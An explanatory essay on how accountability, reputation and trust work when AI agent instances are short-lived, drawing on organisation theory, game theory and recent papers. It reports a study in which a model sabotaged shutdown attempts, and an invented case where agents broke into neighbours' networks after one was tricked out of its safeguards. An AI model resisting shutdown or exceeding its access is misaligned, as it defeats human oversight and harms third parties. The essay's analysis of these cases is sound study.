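# Accountability, Reputation and Trust When AI Agents Do Not Persist

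## What do accountability, reputation and trust need from a worker who lasts?

Accountability, reputation and trust are ordinary ways people come to depend on work they cannot watch. A firm asks its bookkeeper to explain last quarter's figures, a homeowner hires a roofer on a neighbour's recommendation, and a shopkeeper gives the keys to an assistant who has worked there for ten years. All these dealings assume that the worker will still be the same person next week. Organisation theorists, economists and lawyers have studied such dealings for decades, mostly with people and firms in mind, which usually last.

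An AI agent is a software system in which a language model, a program that produces text in response to text, carries out a task by taking actions such as searching files, writing code or sending messages. Organisations often start an agent for one job and shut it down when the job ends. They can run a thousand copies at once, and a copy may have no information about what earlier copies did. How much this matters depends on how accountability, reputation and trust depended on workers lasting, and most of the answer is in the older literature on people.

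### Models, instances and orchestrators

A language model consists of weights, which are billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. When training ends, the developer freezes the weights and releases them under a name as a model version. Running a model version does not change its weights, so they are the same after a million jobs as they were before the first.

An instance is one run of a model version. Apart from the weights, it has only the text in its context window, which has a maximum length and holds its instructions, the files it has opened, the messages it has received and its own earlier output. When the run ends, this text is lost unless somebody saved it. Some systems add a memory file, a document outside the model that one instance writes to and a later one reads. A configured agent is a model version together with its instructions, tools, permissions and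 any memory files. This is roughly what a firm means by "our invoicing agent". The owner is the person or organisation that deploys the agent and answers for it.

For larger jobs, firms often use an orchestrator, a program (frequently an instance itself) that divides the work, starts other instances and collects their results. Suppose a software company wants to replace an outdated payment library in ten parts of its product. The orchestrator starts ten instances of one model version and assigns each a part. Each instance edits its code, runs the tests and returns a short summary. The orchestrator merges the edits and closes all ten instances, perhaps forty minutes after it started them. Three weeks later a customer notices that invoices in one currency round the wrong way, and an engineer finds the fault in the part that the seventh instance handled.

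The manager would like to ask why. She can start another instance of the same model version with the same instructions, and it may well give a fluent explanation, but it would be reading the code for the first time.

### Accountability

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, who writes about public administration, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever may call the actor to account, such as a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens prefers "consequences" to "sanctions" because forums also approve and reward, and because an ombudsman with no formal power to punish can still secure redress. His definition still requires that consequences be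 possible because otherwise, he argues, the actor is only supplying information.

Accountability under this definition differs from transparency, since an organisation can publish everything without any particular forum examining it. It is also narrower than control, which includes orders that a superior gives in advance, whereas accountability concerns past conduct.

Accountability also differs from causal responsibility and from blame. Causal responsibility is a factual matter of whose acts or omissions helped to bring about the outcome. Blame is one verdict that a forum may reach, but it may equally reach a favourable one. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Johan Olsen, who treats "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility" as one component of accountability, alongside applying standards and having the means to sanction. In the invoice case, the seventh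 instance wrote the faulty line and the engineer's instructions left out the rounding rule, so both are causally responsible. The company is accountable to the customer although none of its staff typed the line. The customer might listen to the explanation, find that the contract was ambiguous, and blame nobody.

Large organisations made it difficult to hold individuals to account long before software did. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which outsiders cannot tell who contributed what to a decision, and four ways in which forums deal with it. They can hold the organisation itself to account instead of individuals. They can hold the person at the top responsible for everyone below. They can hold any one member responsible for the whole, which Bovens considers hard to reconcile with modern moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies such as cabinets. Or they can judge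 each person by their actual contribution, as medical disciplinary tribunals do with physicians. Bovens regards this individual approach as morally the most adequate, but it works only if the forum can still reach the individual. Committee members often leave before anyone puts their ideas into practice or discovers that the ideas worked badly, and Bovens calls the decisions they leave behind "orphaned decisions".

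The political scientist Lindberg, who counted well over 100 subtypes and usages of accountability in the literature, objects that this definition's language of actor and forum gives familiar components new names and blurs the line between accountability and other limits on an actor's autonomy. The complaint about vocabulary is fair, but the definition is useful for agents because we can ask of each element whether an instance, a model version or an owner could satisfy it.

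### Does expecting to answer improve the work?

Accountability also has effects in advance, because actors foresee a forum's disapproval and adjust, as Bovens notes. But a worker who will be around to answer for a decision won't necessarily make a better one. Accountability can reduce biases in judgement or make them worse, as Hall (2015) notes in citing Lerner and Tetlock's (1999) review, *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, which asks when it does each and when it leaves biases unchanged.

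The effects of accountability depend heavily on the audience. People tend to think in more complex and self-critical ways, and to anticipate objections, when they learn before seeing the evidence that they will have to justify themselves to an audience whose opinions they do not know. If they already know what the audience thinks, it is easier to adopt its view. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist behind much of this work, told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that political leaders routinely spend time with pollsters whose job is to read the public mood. *Do the Right Thing*, a study of real advertising staff in a simulated meeting about advertising copy, similarly found that accountability sometimes led them to stress information that their key constituencies would find acceptable over the most accurate information.

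It also matters what the worker has to answer for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) reports that researchers on judgement are sceptical of making people answer for results alone, because the resulting anxiety may make them more attached to sunk costs and their thinking less complex. These researchers are more favourable to asking people to account for how they reached a decision. Tetlock's summary to Beck was that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

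A worker who stays on can be questioned later, but whether that makes the worker more careful depends on who asks, what they ask about, and how early the worker knows the questions are coming. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, Tetlock's early essay on the subject also assumed that people generally want to keep the approval of those they answer to. Experiments on people cannot show whether a language model's output would change in the same way if its instructions announced a later review.

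### Reputation and trust

A track record is the set of successes and failures that observers credit to one bearer, which may be a person, a firm or a model version. Reputation is what others believe about the bearer from that record and act on when dealing with it. A reputation may not match the record, because a good record can go unnoticed or a famous bearer can decline. Strangers use a reputation to decide what to expect from the bearer, who also has a reason to protect it. Organisational scholars call this "reputation as hostage". Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie (2006), in *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development*, trace the idea to Shapiro, Sheppard and Cheraskin, who argue that a person who breaks trust risks damage to their name throughout a professional network. That risk deters little if the bearer can drop the name and take another.

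Trust is a state of the person who relies on someone. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defines it as the willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor or control that party. The paper distinguishes trust from cooperation. An employee may cooperate with a colleague she distrusts because a powerful manager would punish him for harming her, which leaves her at little risk. Predictability is not enough for trust either. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, but employees won't risk bringing him bad news.

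Mayer and colleagues trace a person's trustworthiness to three perceived qualities. Ability is skill within a particular domain, so a firm may trust a good analyst with the analysis but not with an important customer. Benevolence is the extent to which the other party wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is adherence to principles that the truster finds acceptable. They propose, as claims to be tested, that integrity matters most at the start of a relationship and benevolence matters more as it continues. A newcomer can learn about someone's integrity from third parties and observation, but evidence of benevolence towards oneself accumulates only through dealings. This suggests that a short-lived worker will have more trouble showing benevolence than ability. The model applies to "another identifiable party" whom the truster perceives as acting with volition,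 and it is unclear whether a single instance meets either condition.

Roy Lewicki and Barbara Bunker gave time a larger role. *Developing and Maintaining Trust in Work Relationships* counts the history of a relationship among the things that determine how much one person trusts another, and describes trust as developing in stages. It begins as calculus-based trust, in which each party weighs the benefits of keeping the relationship against those of cheating or leaving. Dealings with a dry cleaner may never go past this stage, since neither side needs more. After repeated and varied contact, some relationships reach knowledge-based trust, in which one party knows the other well enough to predict his behavior, including faults such as habitual lateness. A few go on to identification-based trust, in which the parties share aims so fully that one can act for the other. Other scholars use "relational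 trust" for trust that grows out of repeated dealings between the same parties.

The measurements only partly support this scheme. In one early questionnaire test, the three types were distinct but moderately correlated, and the findings on knowledge-based trust were inconsistent. Three later studies found evidence for knowledge-based and identification-based trust, and the longitudinal one showed trust developing within relationships over time. But calculus-based trust did not hold up across different kinds of relationship, and the researchers dropped it. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to base dealings with short-lived agents on calculation alone, because the type of trust that requires the least acquaintance is also the one researchers have had the most trouble measuring as a form of trust.

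### The shadow of the future

The calculating part can be stated precisely in game theory as a prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose, without seeing the other's move, whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 points each, and if both defect they get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the other player does, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0.

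Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players meet again. Suppose also that each will cooperate until the other defects, and will then defect for ever. A player who always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). One who defects now gets 5 at once and 1 in each later round, an expected 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when

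3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ),

and multiplying through by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is that gain plus the 2 points the cheater loses in each later round.

| Chance of another round | Expected number of rounds | Points from always cooperating | Points from defecting now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
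| 0.25 | 1.33 | 4 | 5.33 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 30 | 14 |

When an employer discards a worker after one task, the chance of another round is zero. The other player can still threaten never to cooperate again, but the threat is empty because no further round will come. Economists and political scientists call the weight of expected later dealings the shadow of the future, which is absent in this case.

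The same logic can sustain cooperation at work. Kramer and Cook, in *Trust and Distrust in Organizations*, describe Gary Miller's account of a supervisor who relaxes surveillance and workers who put in more effort than the rules demand. Miller argues that this apparent exchange of gifts may equally rest on two threats, since the supervisor can start watching closely again and the workers can do the bare minimum. He adds that repeated games have many stable outcomes, some better for everyone than others, and that trust helps people move to the better ones. A δ above 0.5 therefore makes cooperation sustainable but does not guarantee it, because two players who both expect defection will go on defecting.

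People don't always need the threat of future consequences to trust or cooperate with each other. In one well-known trust game, which Lewicki and colleagues cite, participants risked their own money on another player with little sign that the other would return the favour. Habit and conscience presumably have some of the effect that this threat has in the model. An AI agent's nearest counterpart to habit and conscience would be whatever dispositions training has left in its weights.

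The calculation also applies only to a party that collects the points. A discarded instance has no later rounds in which to suffer for defecting or benefit from the 5 points, but its owner normally does.

### Five jobs that persistence does

For retaliation to work in the game, the players must be able to tell that they are facing the same opponent, have a record of the last move, and mind losing points. Accountability also needs someone to answer questions, and the later stages of trust need a shared history. A human employee meets all five needs simply by staying: others can recognise her, she carries a record, she is there to explain, she has something to lose, and she holds relationships. But a person can have some of these without the others. A retired surgeon can still explain an old operation although he has little left to lose by it, and a builder who deposits a bond has something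 to lose on his first day, before anyone knows him.

Being able to recognise a worker again makes it possible to reward or punish the right one. People can usually recognise each other by a face or a signature, with little effort. The ten instances in the payment job had the same weights. They might also have shared a name and login, in which case a customer who wanted to avoid one of them could not have told it from the others.

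The employee's successes and failures stay attached to her name, and a future employer can ask about them. She also learns from them, and someone who has once shipped a rounding error tends to check for the next. The seventh instance carried no such record and did not learn. Its mistake did not change the model's weights, so unless someone edits the instructions or a memory file, the next instance is just as likely to make it.

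The first two stages of accountability require the worker to be there to explain. A columnist in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, notes that investigators can interview an employee, but an agent may have ended hours or days before anyone suspects a problem, so they must rely on whatever evidence the organisation preserved while the agent ran. This is one practitioner's opinion, though the point hardly needs data. Interviews are imperfect too, since employees forget and shade their accounts in their own favour.

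Consequences have force when the person facing them has something to lose. For the employee, this may be wages, a licence, a promotion or her standing among colleagues. She must have it before the misconduct, and the forum must still be able to take it away afterwards. The SC Media column argues that agents cannot be held accountable at all, and that each should therefore have a named human owner who remains accountable for what it may do and what it does. In terms of the game, the payoffs then go to a player who expects to be there for the next round.

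Maintaining a relationship is the hardest job to describe as a function, because part of it depends on the other person. A long-serving account manager knows which complaints her client means seriously, and the client knows that she has taken his side before, against her own interests. When she leaves, her successor can read the file but still has to start near the beginning with him. Human organisations have learned to manage such departures, and a memory file can likewise tell a new AI instance what the client prefers. But benevolence, as Mayer and colleagues define it, suggests a specific attachment to the person who trusts, and the new instance was not there when the client came to rely on the agent.

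## What persists when an agent instance does not?

A customer who uses a firm's AI agent deals with the model's weights, perhaps a memory file, a name, a login, and the company that set the agent up. Most of these outlast the instance that does the work, and any of them might carry a track record or a penalty in the instance's place. To do so as well as an employee does, a candidate would have to last, be hard to duplicate, be recognisable to people outside the firm, and have something a sanction could take away. The table compares seven candidates on these four criteria.

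| Bearer | How long it lasts | Copying and forking | Can outsiders recognise it? | Can a sanction reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instance | Until the task or session ends, often minutes | Anyone holding its saved context can copy it, branch it or return it to an earlier point | Rarely, unless the system gives each run its own identifier | Someone can stop it while it runs, but not afterwards |
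| Model version | Until the developer retires it; the files can last indefinitely | Exact copies run in parallel | By name, though few can check which version produced an output | The developer can withdraw or replace it, which affects every user |
| Configured agent with memory | As long as the owner maintains it | The owner can copy every part, and the copies then diverge | By name and manner, but changes to its parts are invisible | The owner can restrict, rewrite or delete it |
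| Named persona | As long as anyone uses the description | Easy, even onto another model | By name and style, which others can imitate | Only through the name's reputation |
| Account or key | Until it expires or someone revokes it | Several agents can share one, and replacements may be cheap | Reliably, but it identifies only whoever holds it | The issuer can revoke it or freeze any money attached |
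| Owner | Usually years | No, though a firm can set up subsidiaries | Through contracts, registers and a public name | Yes, through damages, fines, lost licences and lost customers |
| Developer | Usually years | No, with the same exception | Yes, if the owner discloses whose model it uses | Yes, though it may know nothing of the job in question |

### From the instance to the developer

Even an instance is hard to identify, because one conversation may run on many chips in several data centres. In the philosophical paper *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin favour the view that the individual people talk to is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. But some services switch between a standard model and a reasoning model partway through, and on this view such a conversation can involve more than one mind. A manager doesn't need to settle how many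 minds are involved, but she should know that one chat log may contain the work of two model versions.

Most companies that offer leading models also let users rewind an instance by returning to an earlier message and continuing from there. *The Artificial Self*, a paper on how AI systems represent themselves, describes the resulting imbalance. A user whose attempt at manipulation fails can learn from the refusal, go back, and try a different approach on an instance that has no information about the first attempt. The paper also raises the question of how anyone could hold an AI to a promise. An instance that ends this afternoon cannot keep a promise due next month, so one of the other bearers in the table would have to keep it.

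A model version lasts long enough to have a record, but that record is too broad because it covers every deployment. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) treat two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently. If the developer withdrew the version behind the faulty invoices, every firm whose invoices were right would lose it too. A customer also cannot easily confirm which version a firm runs. Developers publish model cards that describe a model's training data, intended use and test results, but as Otsuka and colleagues note, the cards contain no cryptographic proof that the model in use is the one described.

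The configured agent is closest to what a customer thinks of as the worker. Its owner can change its instructions, tools and underlying model overnight without changing its name, and can run thousands of instances under that name at once.

A persona is a character with a name, a voice and professed values that a model takes on. *"This Is So Claude!"* (2026) separates recognising an AI's character from re-identifying an individual. People do both when they recognise a friend's voice on the telephone, but a reply that is typical of a persona doesn't show which instance wrote it. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that agents kept to a persona reliably when the surrounding system anchored it. Without that anchor, the conversation so far could either sustain or undo the persona, and an agent could recover its conversational manner without recovering the identity.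 In the *Persona self-replication experiment*, a persona that arose on one set of weights migrated to others with decent fidelity when it could fine-tune them (adjust them by further training) and had another model's help.

Outsiders can check accounts and cryptographic keys more reliably than personas. A cryptographic key is a secret number used to sign messages, and others can verify the signature without learning the secret. A valid signature shows that the sender has the key but doesn't identify the person or program using it. According to figures cited by Otsuka and colleagues, only 21.9 per cent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, while 45.6 per cent run them on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use with one another. Revoking a shared key stops every agent that uses it.

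Owners and developers are mostly ordinary companies with bank accounts, licences and reputations to lose. They are the only bearers in the table that clearly meet the requirement of having something at stake. Their weakness is that they are removed from the act. The owner of the invoicing agent did not choose how to round, and the developer may never have heard of the customer.

### What a memory file restores

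A memory file seems the natural way to give an agent continuity between sessions, and it helps regular users a good deal. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and relies on a program outside the model for its continuity. The program inserts a fixed statement of who Ada is at every call, and in every session it adds an identity card that includes eleven values, each with a description of how it can go wrong. It also retrieves relevant notes from earlier sessions, so this month's instance may be able to refer to a deadline the user mentioned last month.

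Ada's card and notes are stored outside the model's weights, so they would work with another model. This means Ada can persist after Anthropic retires a version of Sonnet, but also that nothing ties the card and notes to one agent.

Sonia Farrell Pearson's *One AI, two AI, red AI, blue AI* (2026) shows how quickly this becomes confusing. She imagines that you set up an assistant called Spot on a fictional model, Fission 4.3, and give it access to your email and calendar. It works so well that you make a copy for your sister, with the same personality and some of its memories of you but without access to your accounts. She calls it Spotty. Later you move Spot to Fission 4.4, which makes it friendlier and its jokes worse, while Spotty stays on 4.3 and your sister rewrites its instructions to make it less agreeable. You and hundreds of strangers then add the same corrective prompt to your Fission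 agents. Pearson asks how many Spots there are, and finds that it is not obvious whether any given agent is Spot.

Suppose Spot had mishandled a confidential email before you made the copy. Spotty may remember doing it, but it has new instructions and a new user. Spot has the name and the original user, but it runs on different weights. A bad review under the name "Spot" would not count against Spotty. You could also delete the memory entry about the email, and the next instance would then give an honest-sounding report of a clean record. A dishonest employee can hide a failure, but her employer can't erase her memory of it.

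Owners also have commercial reasons to copy memory. In *Synergy*, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2026) present an agent that accumulates memories, notes, skills and lasting contacts, and so becomes recognisable as a distinct participant. But they also want at least some of what it learns to be transferable to new instances. A firm whose agent has become good at handling insurance claims will want fifty copies. All fifty would start with the same experience, and none would have a better case than the others for having earned it.

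### The home-network story

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) opens with an invented case that combines these difficulties. In 2030, a householder accepts an offer from the Claude app to speed up a slow internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some measure the network's performance, and others consult a service built on GPT-7. Small, cheap agents running the open-source model Qwen probe the router's settings and nearby access points, and Alexa, which runs the home's automation, coordinates with them all. Twenty minutes later, Alexa reports that a 60 per cent improvement is possible, and the householder declines to look at the details.

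Three months later two FBI agents knock at the door. The home network has been using neighbours' access points, including one that belongs to a defence contractor. Some AI found known weaknesses in them, entered default passwords and connected, which may be a federal crime.

The householder asks Claude to investigate. The Qwen agents had consulted MeshBoost, a crowd-sourced network-mapping service, and passed data back to the Claude and GPT agents, which worked out configurations together. At some point, an AI that identified itself as a particular build of Claude 6.1-Agent authorised one of the routings. Nobody claims that agent. MeshBoost maintains that its AIs only relay what users provide, and the Qwen instances ended months ago. The investigators have a name and a build number, but any program could have supplied those.

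One of the two problems Arbel and colleagues separate is thin identity, which means tying an AI's action to a responsible human, much as know-your-customer rules require banks to find out who is behind an account. In the story, this means finding whoever was directing the unclaimed agent, which might be the householder, MeshBoost or a stranger. In one version they consider, a single user has tricked an instance of GPT-7 out of its safeguards and started fifteen Qwen agents, which lure an innocent Claude into the intrusion. In another, a subagent merely assumed that the routers were open to the public, and the question is whether any human was careless. People will also obstruct the search. Even a well-meaning owner may prefer that its agents be hard to trace in case something goes wrong, and starting another instance is far easier than stealing a human identity.

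Thick identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with stable, coherent goals, so that the law has something to penalize when no human could reasonably have prevented the harm.

### Is a responsible human enough?

Arbel and colleagues think not. Some owners will be abroad, dead or unable to pay, but the main argument concerns owners whom a court can reach, and rests on a comparison with employment. Suppose a Walmart employee commits murder and the law can punish only Walmart. Punishing the company sometimes makes sense, as when a manager ordered the murder or failed to screen the employee. But often the company could not have known, while the employee knew his own plans and could have refrained.

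They see AI agents in the same position. An agent's goals emerge from its training data and rewards, the developer's and user's instructions, and what it encounters as it works. No one can predict all the decisions that follow, and monitoring each one would cost more than the agent saves. They conclude that the law must also be able to take something from the agent, and they propose a registered company run by AIs for this purpose. This doesn't require agents to be conscious, only to change what they do when an option becomes less worthwhile, as they already do when a tool fails or a computer is too slow. For sceptics, the article also cites an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties.

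That simulation suggests that a model may choose differently when the penalties are part of the situation presented to it, but it does not show that an agent halfway through a network job would take liability into account, as the argument requires. The penalty also has to influence the decision entirely in advance, because the instance that decides will have ended long before a court rules. That instance would need to have a goal that a later loss of money could frustrate, and be able to foresee the loss.

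The opposing view is that the law needs no such agent. Arbel and colleagues quote the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who wrote in 2015 that the law does not treat AI systems as having rights or responsibilities, so the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings. They also cite Maarten Herbosch, who argued in 2025 that agents were still quite limited and needed constant consultation with humans, which weakened the case for treating them as "e-persons". Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, whom they cite as well, argued the same year that technical and commercial arrangements already constrain much bad conduct by agents, and that responsibility should remain with humans and the firms that deploy them.

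Herbosch's reason becomes weaker as agents work for longer without supervision, and Arbel and colleagues already call it dated. Balkin's doesn't depend on how capable the agents are. The law can make an owner pay for harm that no amount of care would have prevented, as it makes employers pay for much of the harm their employees cause at work. Arbel and colleagues reply that such liability deters nobody and may seem unfair. But it can still affect whether an owner deploys an agent and what permissions the owner gives it, and the owner makes both choices knowingly. The comparison with the murderer is also weaker than it looks, because he has wages and liberty to lose, whereas an agent has nothing to lose until the law gives it something. But where owners cannot pay or are out of reach, dividing duties among humans leaves the victim with no useful claim.

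### One agent or two?

Thick identity also requires the law to count agents correctly, and Arbel and colleagues use twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why. Anna takes the blame whenever either twin misbehaves. If Betty doesn't care what happens to Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty. If instead each twin is content as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna will confess to Betty's wrongs and give Betty her own money before a court can seize it. Because the twins' goals differ between the two cases, the law should treat them as two agents in the first and as one in the second.

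Two instances of one model version can likewise count as one agent or two. If a buyer and a seller each use the same version to negotiate a contract, the instances have identical weights but opposed instructions. For the purposes of the deal they are two parties, although they may well make the same mistakes. The ten instances in the payment job, by contrast, worked for one owner towards one result, so they can count as one agent.

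Between these cases, the answer depends on what the instances share. Suppose the orchestrator starts an eleventh instance to review the code that the seventh wrote. The reviewer has the same weights, so it is likely to overlook similar faults. If it also reads the seventh's working notes, or continues in the same context, it may adopt the seventh's assumptions. If the developer rewarded writer and reviewer jointly for finished work, the reviewer may have learned to let faults through. A reviewer rewarded for finding faults is more likely to report them. An auditor worried about repeated errors should therefore ask about weights, and one worried about collusion should also ask about shared memory, instructions and rewards. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) complain that much of the literature presupposes an answer to the question of identity but has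 no framework for counting these systems.

Goals do not always settle the matter either. Arbel and colleagues imagine two Claude instances, one told to book a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen, and concede that it is hard to say whether they would cooperate or compete. It might depend on whether each instance's goal is for the user to have a flight or to book the flight itself.

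Some experimental evidence suggests that models' behaviour depends on where the boundary lies. According to Arbel and colleagues, Palisade Research found that OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged an attempt to shut it down in 79 of 100 initial runs. Among models that already resisted, resistance rose when the prompt added that the machine held the only copy of the model and that the model would never run again. Arbel and colleagues read this as a sign that some models extend self-interested concern to their copies. That is possible, but the added sentence also makes the scene more dramatic, and a model trained on human stories might respond to that alone.

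*Models differ in identity propensities* reports experiments that varied whether the boundary of an AI's identity was drawn around the instance, the weights or all the instances running at once. Models differed in which boundary they favoured. According to *The Artificial Self*, telling an AI to adopt a different boundary can change its behaviour as much as giving it different goals. An owner can therefore turn two agents into one, or one into two, by editing a sentence in their instructions. A court that had to penalise the right agent would need to know what those instructions said at the time.

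## How do human organisations sustain trust when their members come and go?

Consultants leave when a project ends, founders retire, and after forty years a firm may have replaced everyone who worked in it. Yet strangers on a new project rely on one another, and customers keep trusting an old firm. Researchers have offered explanations of how people come to trust colleagues they have just met, and of why someone who will soon leave would still behave well. Each explanation relies on something about people that an AI instance may lack.

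### Swift trust

A hospital can put together a surgeon, an anaesthetist and nurses who have never met, and within an hour they depend on one another. *Swift Trust and Temporary Groups* (Meyerson, Weick and colleagues, 1996) calls this swift trust. Members of a temporary team have no time to build a shared history, so they judge each other by role and category. The nurse relies on this anaesthetist because of what she already expects of anaesthetists in general.

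The paper proposes that trust develops faster when people deal with each other through roles rather than as individuals, and that inconsistent behaviour or blurred roles reduce trust. It also proposes that trust develops faster when the labour pool is small. A freelancer who lets one crew down in a small trade will soon meet some of the same people again, or their friends.

Kroeger, Racko and Burchell (2020), in *How to create trust quickly*, surveyed 172 project managers to compare seven possible bases of swift trust drawn from the literature. Each manager recalled their last completed project and rated the team's early trust in ability, benevolence and integrity, the three qualities that Mayer and colleagues distinguish. Clear roles predicted all three kinds of trust, with standardised coefficients of 0.50 for ability, 0.45 for integrity and 0.24 for benevolence. (A coefficient of 0.50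 means that managers who rated role clarity one standard deviation higher rated trust half a standard deviation higher, after allowing for the other factors.) Expecting to work with the same people again also predicted all three, most strongly benevolence, at 0.43. A good reputation from earlier work predicted only trust in ability, at 0.16. Certificates, professional memberships and a manager's general inclination to trust people did not predict any of the three.

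The result on certificates fits poorly with the importance Meyerson and colleagues give to categories, although a clearly defined role may already convey much of what a certificate would. The survey cannot show that expecting to work together again produced the trust, because a manager whose project went well may both remember trusting the team early on and hope to work with it again.

Robert, Dennis and Hung (2009), in *Individual Swift Trust and Knowledge-Based Trust in Face-to-Face and Virtual Team Members*, separated first impressions from later ones by controlling what people knew and when. They had 203 business students read about a team project involving three invented students. Beforehand, they gave the participants a sham perception test, told them all that they were "grounding-oriented", and described one of the invented students, Tom, the same way. At this stage, trust depended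 on the participant's own disposition to trust (0.317) and less on the group feeling this created (0.132). The participants then read the team's exchanges, in which Peter was skilled but late, Jane kept her promises but made mistakes, and Tom was kind but not much use.

After that, disposition and group feeling no longer had a significant effect. Perceived ability (0.422) and integrity (0.298) now mattered most, and benevolence less (0.138). The statistical model, which also included the first judgement as a predictor, explained 56 per cent of the variation in willingness to rely on a character, up from 16 per cent. People who had trusted a character at first remained somewhat more willing to rely on him or her. The participants were judging written characters, so they had nothing to lose by misjudging them.

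Some of this carries over to AI instances. An orchestrator can give each instance a role as clear as any in Kroeger's projects, and a user who watches an instance work can judge its ability within minutes. But the instance lacks the other strong predictor in the survey, the expectation of working together again.

Roles are also less informative when anyone can assign them. A nurse can reasonably expect an anaesthetist to be competent because medical schools and hospitals have turned many candidates away, and because each anaesthetist has a reputation elsewhere to protect. An AI instance is a tax adviser because somebody wrote that in its instructions, and the same model could have been instructed to act as an anaesthetist. Its role is informative only to the extent that someone has tested the model with those instructions on tax work.

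### Why work hard for an organisation you will leave?

In a repeated game, a known last round removes the reason to cooperate, and the same problem could arise in organisations because every career ends. Cremer's *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations* (1986) showed that people with finite careers can still have reason to cooperate if the organisation itself does not end. Dickson and Shepsle's *Working and Shirking* sets out the mechanism simply enough to follow with numbers.

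In a hypothetical partnership with a junior, a mid-career and a senior partner, each partner stays for three years. At the end of every year the senior retires, the others move up and a new junior joins. Each year every partner decides whether to make an extra effort, which gives each of the three partners 2 points but takes 3 points from the one who makes it. That partner therefore loses 1 point overall, while the partnership as a whole gains 3. If the partnership lasted only one year, nobody would make the effort.

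Now suppose the practice in the partnership is that the junior and mid-career partners work while the senior does not, and that if either of them fails to work, nobody ever works again. With two people working, everyone receives 4 points a year.

| Partner | Points this year under the practice | Points over the rest of the career under the practice | Points over the rest of the career after shirking now |
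|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 | 2 |
| Mid-career | 4 − 3 = 1 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 |
| Senior | 4 | 4 | 4 (the practice lets the senior shirk) |

A junior who shirks gets 2 points from the mid-career partner's effort and nothing in later years, so working is clearly better, and it is still better a year later. The senior has no future in the partnership and does no work, but the others don't expect any. The reward for working in the early years comes at the end, from a newcomer who was not there when the senior earned it and who works in order to receive the same reward later. Cremer applied the idea to careers and showed that it can be optimal to give the youngest workers the most arduous tasks. Dickson and Shepsle give the example of a legislative party whose newer members do the "donkey work".

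The mechanism depends on four conditions. First, the organisation must have no known end date. If the partners knew that it would close in year ten, nobody would work that year. The mid-career partner in year nine would then have no reward to wait for and would not work either, and the same reasoning would apply to every earlier year. Second, members must be able to see what their predecessors did. Where an organisation observes contributions only imperfectly, Lancia and Russo (2018), in *Sustaining Cooperation Through Strategic Self-Interested Actions*, find that it can enforce cooperation more easily by linking rewards to members' effort in activities outside it. An AI instance has no such activities. Third, members must stay long enough to collect their rewards. Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proves that they can sustain approximately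 any mutually beneficial outcome if their lives and the periods in which they overlap are long enough. Fourth, members must expect one another to follow the practice. A partnership in which nobody ever works is equally stable, because a junior who is the only one to work loses a point.

These arrangements fail if a career lasts only one task. Dickson and Shepsle point out that nobody contributes in the last period of a career, and an instance discarded after one task is always in its last period. An owner could keep an instance running longer, but it is unclear what its reward at the end would be. A senior partner enjoys a quiet final year, but an owner has no reason to pay for an idle instance, and we have little idea whether an instance would value being idle.

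Short-lived workers can still have a stake in the future if they care about their successors. *A "Super" Folk Theorem for Dynastic Repeated Games* (Anderlini, Gerardi and Lagunoff, 2006) studies successive generations of players whose preferences replicate those of a player who lives for ever. An AI instance that cared about later instances in this way would have something to lose even after its run ended. But that concern would have to come from its training or instructions, and anyone able to instil it could try to instil careful work directly.

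### Do people cooperate this way in experiments?

*Cooperation in An Overlapping Generations Experiment* (Offerman, Potters and Verbon, 1998) tested a version in which each person chooses only once, which is closer to the situation of a discarded instance than a three-year career is. Students chose A or B in sequence, and each student's payoff also depended on the next student's choice. A student who chose A received 50 guilders if the next student also chose A, but only 15 if the next student chose B. A student who chose B received 70 if the next student chose A and 30 if the next student chose B. Everyone would therefore earn more if all chose A than if all chose B. After each choice there was a 90 per cent chance that another student would follow, and each student could see every earlier choice. Choosing A made sense only for a student who expected the next one to reward it by choosing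 A too.

Most students did not expect this. Without advice, they chose A in only 5 of 31 cases. When they wrote down complete strategies, 28 of 39 said they would choose B whatever had happened before, and only two thought of a rule that rewarded or punished earlier players. In a second treatment, the researchers passed on a previous participant's recommendation to choose A if everyone before had done so, and B otherwise. Students then chose A in 11 of 30 cases, but the increase was only marginally significant.

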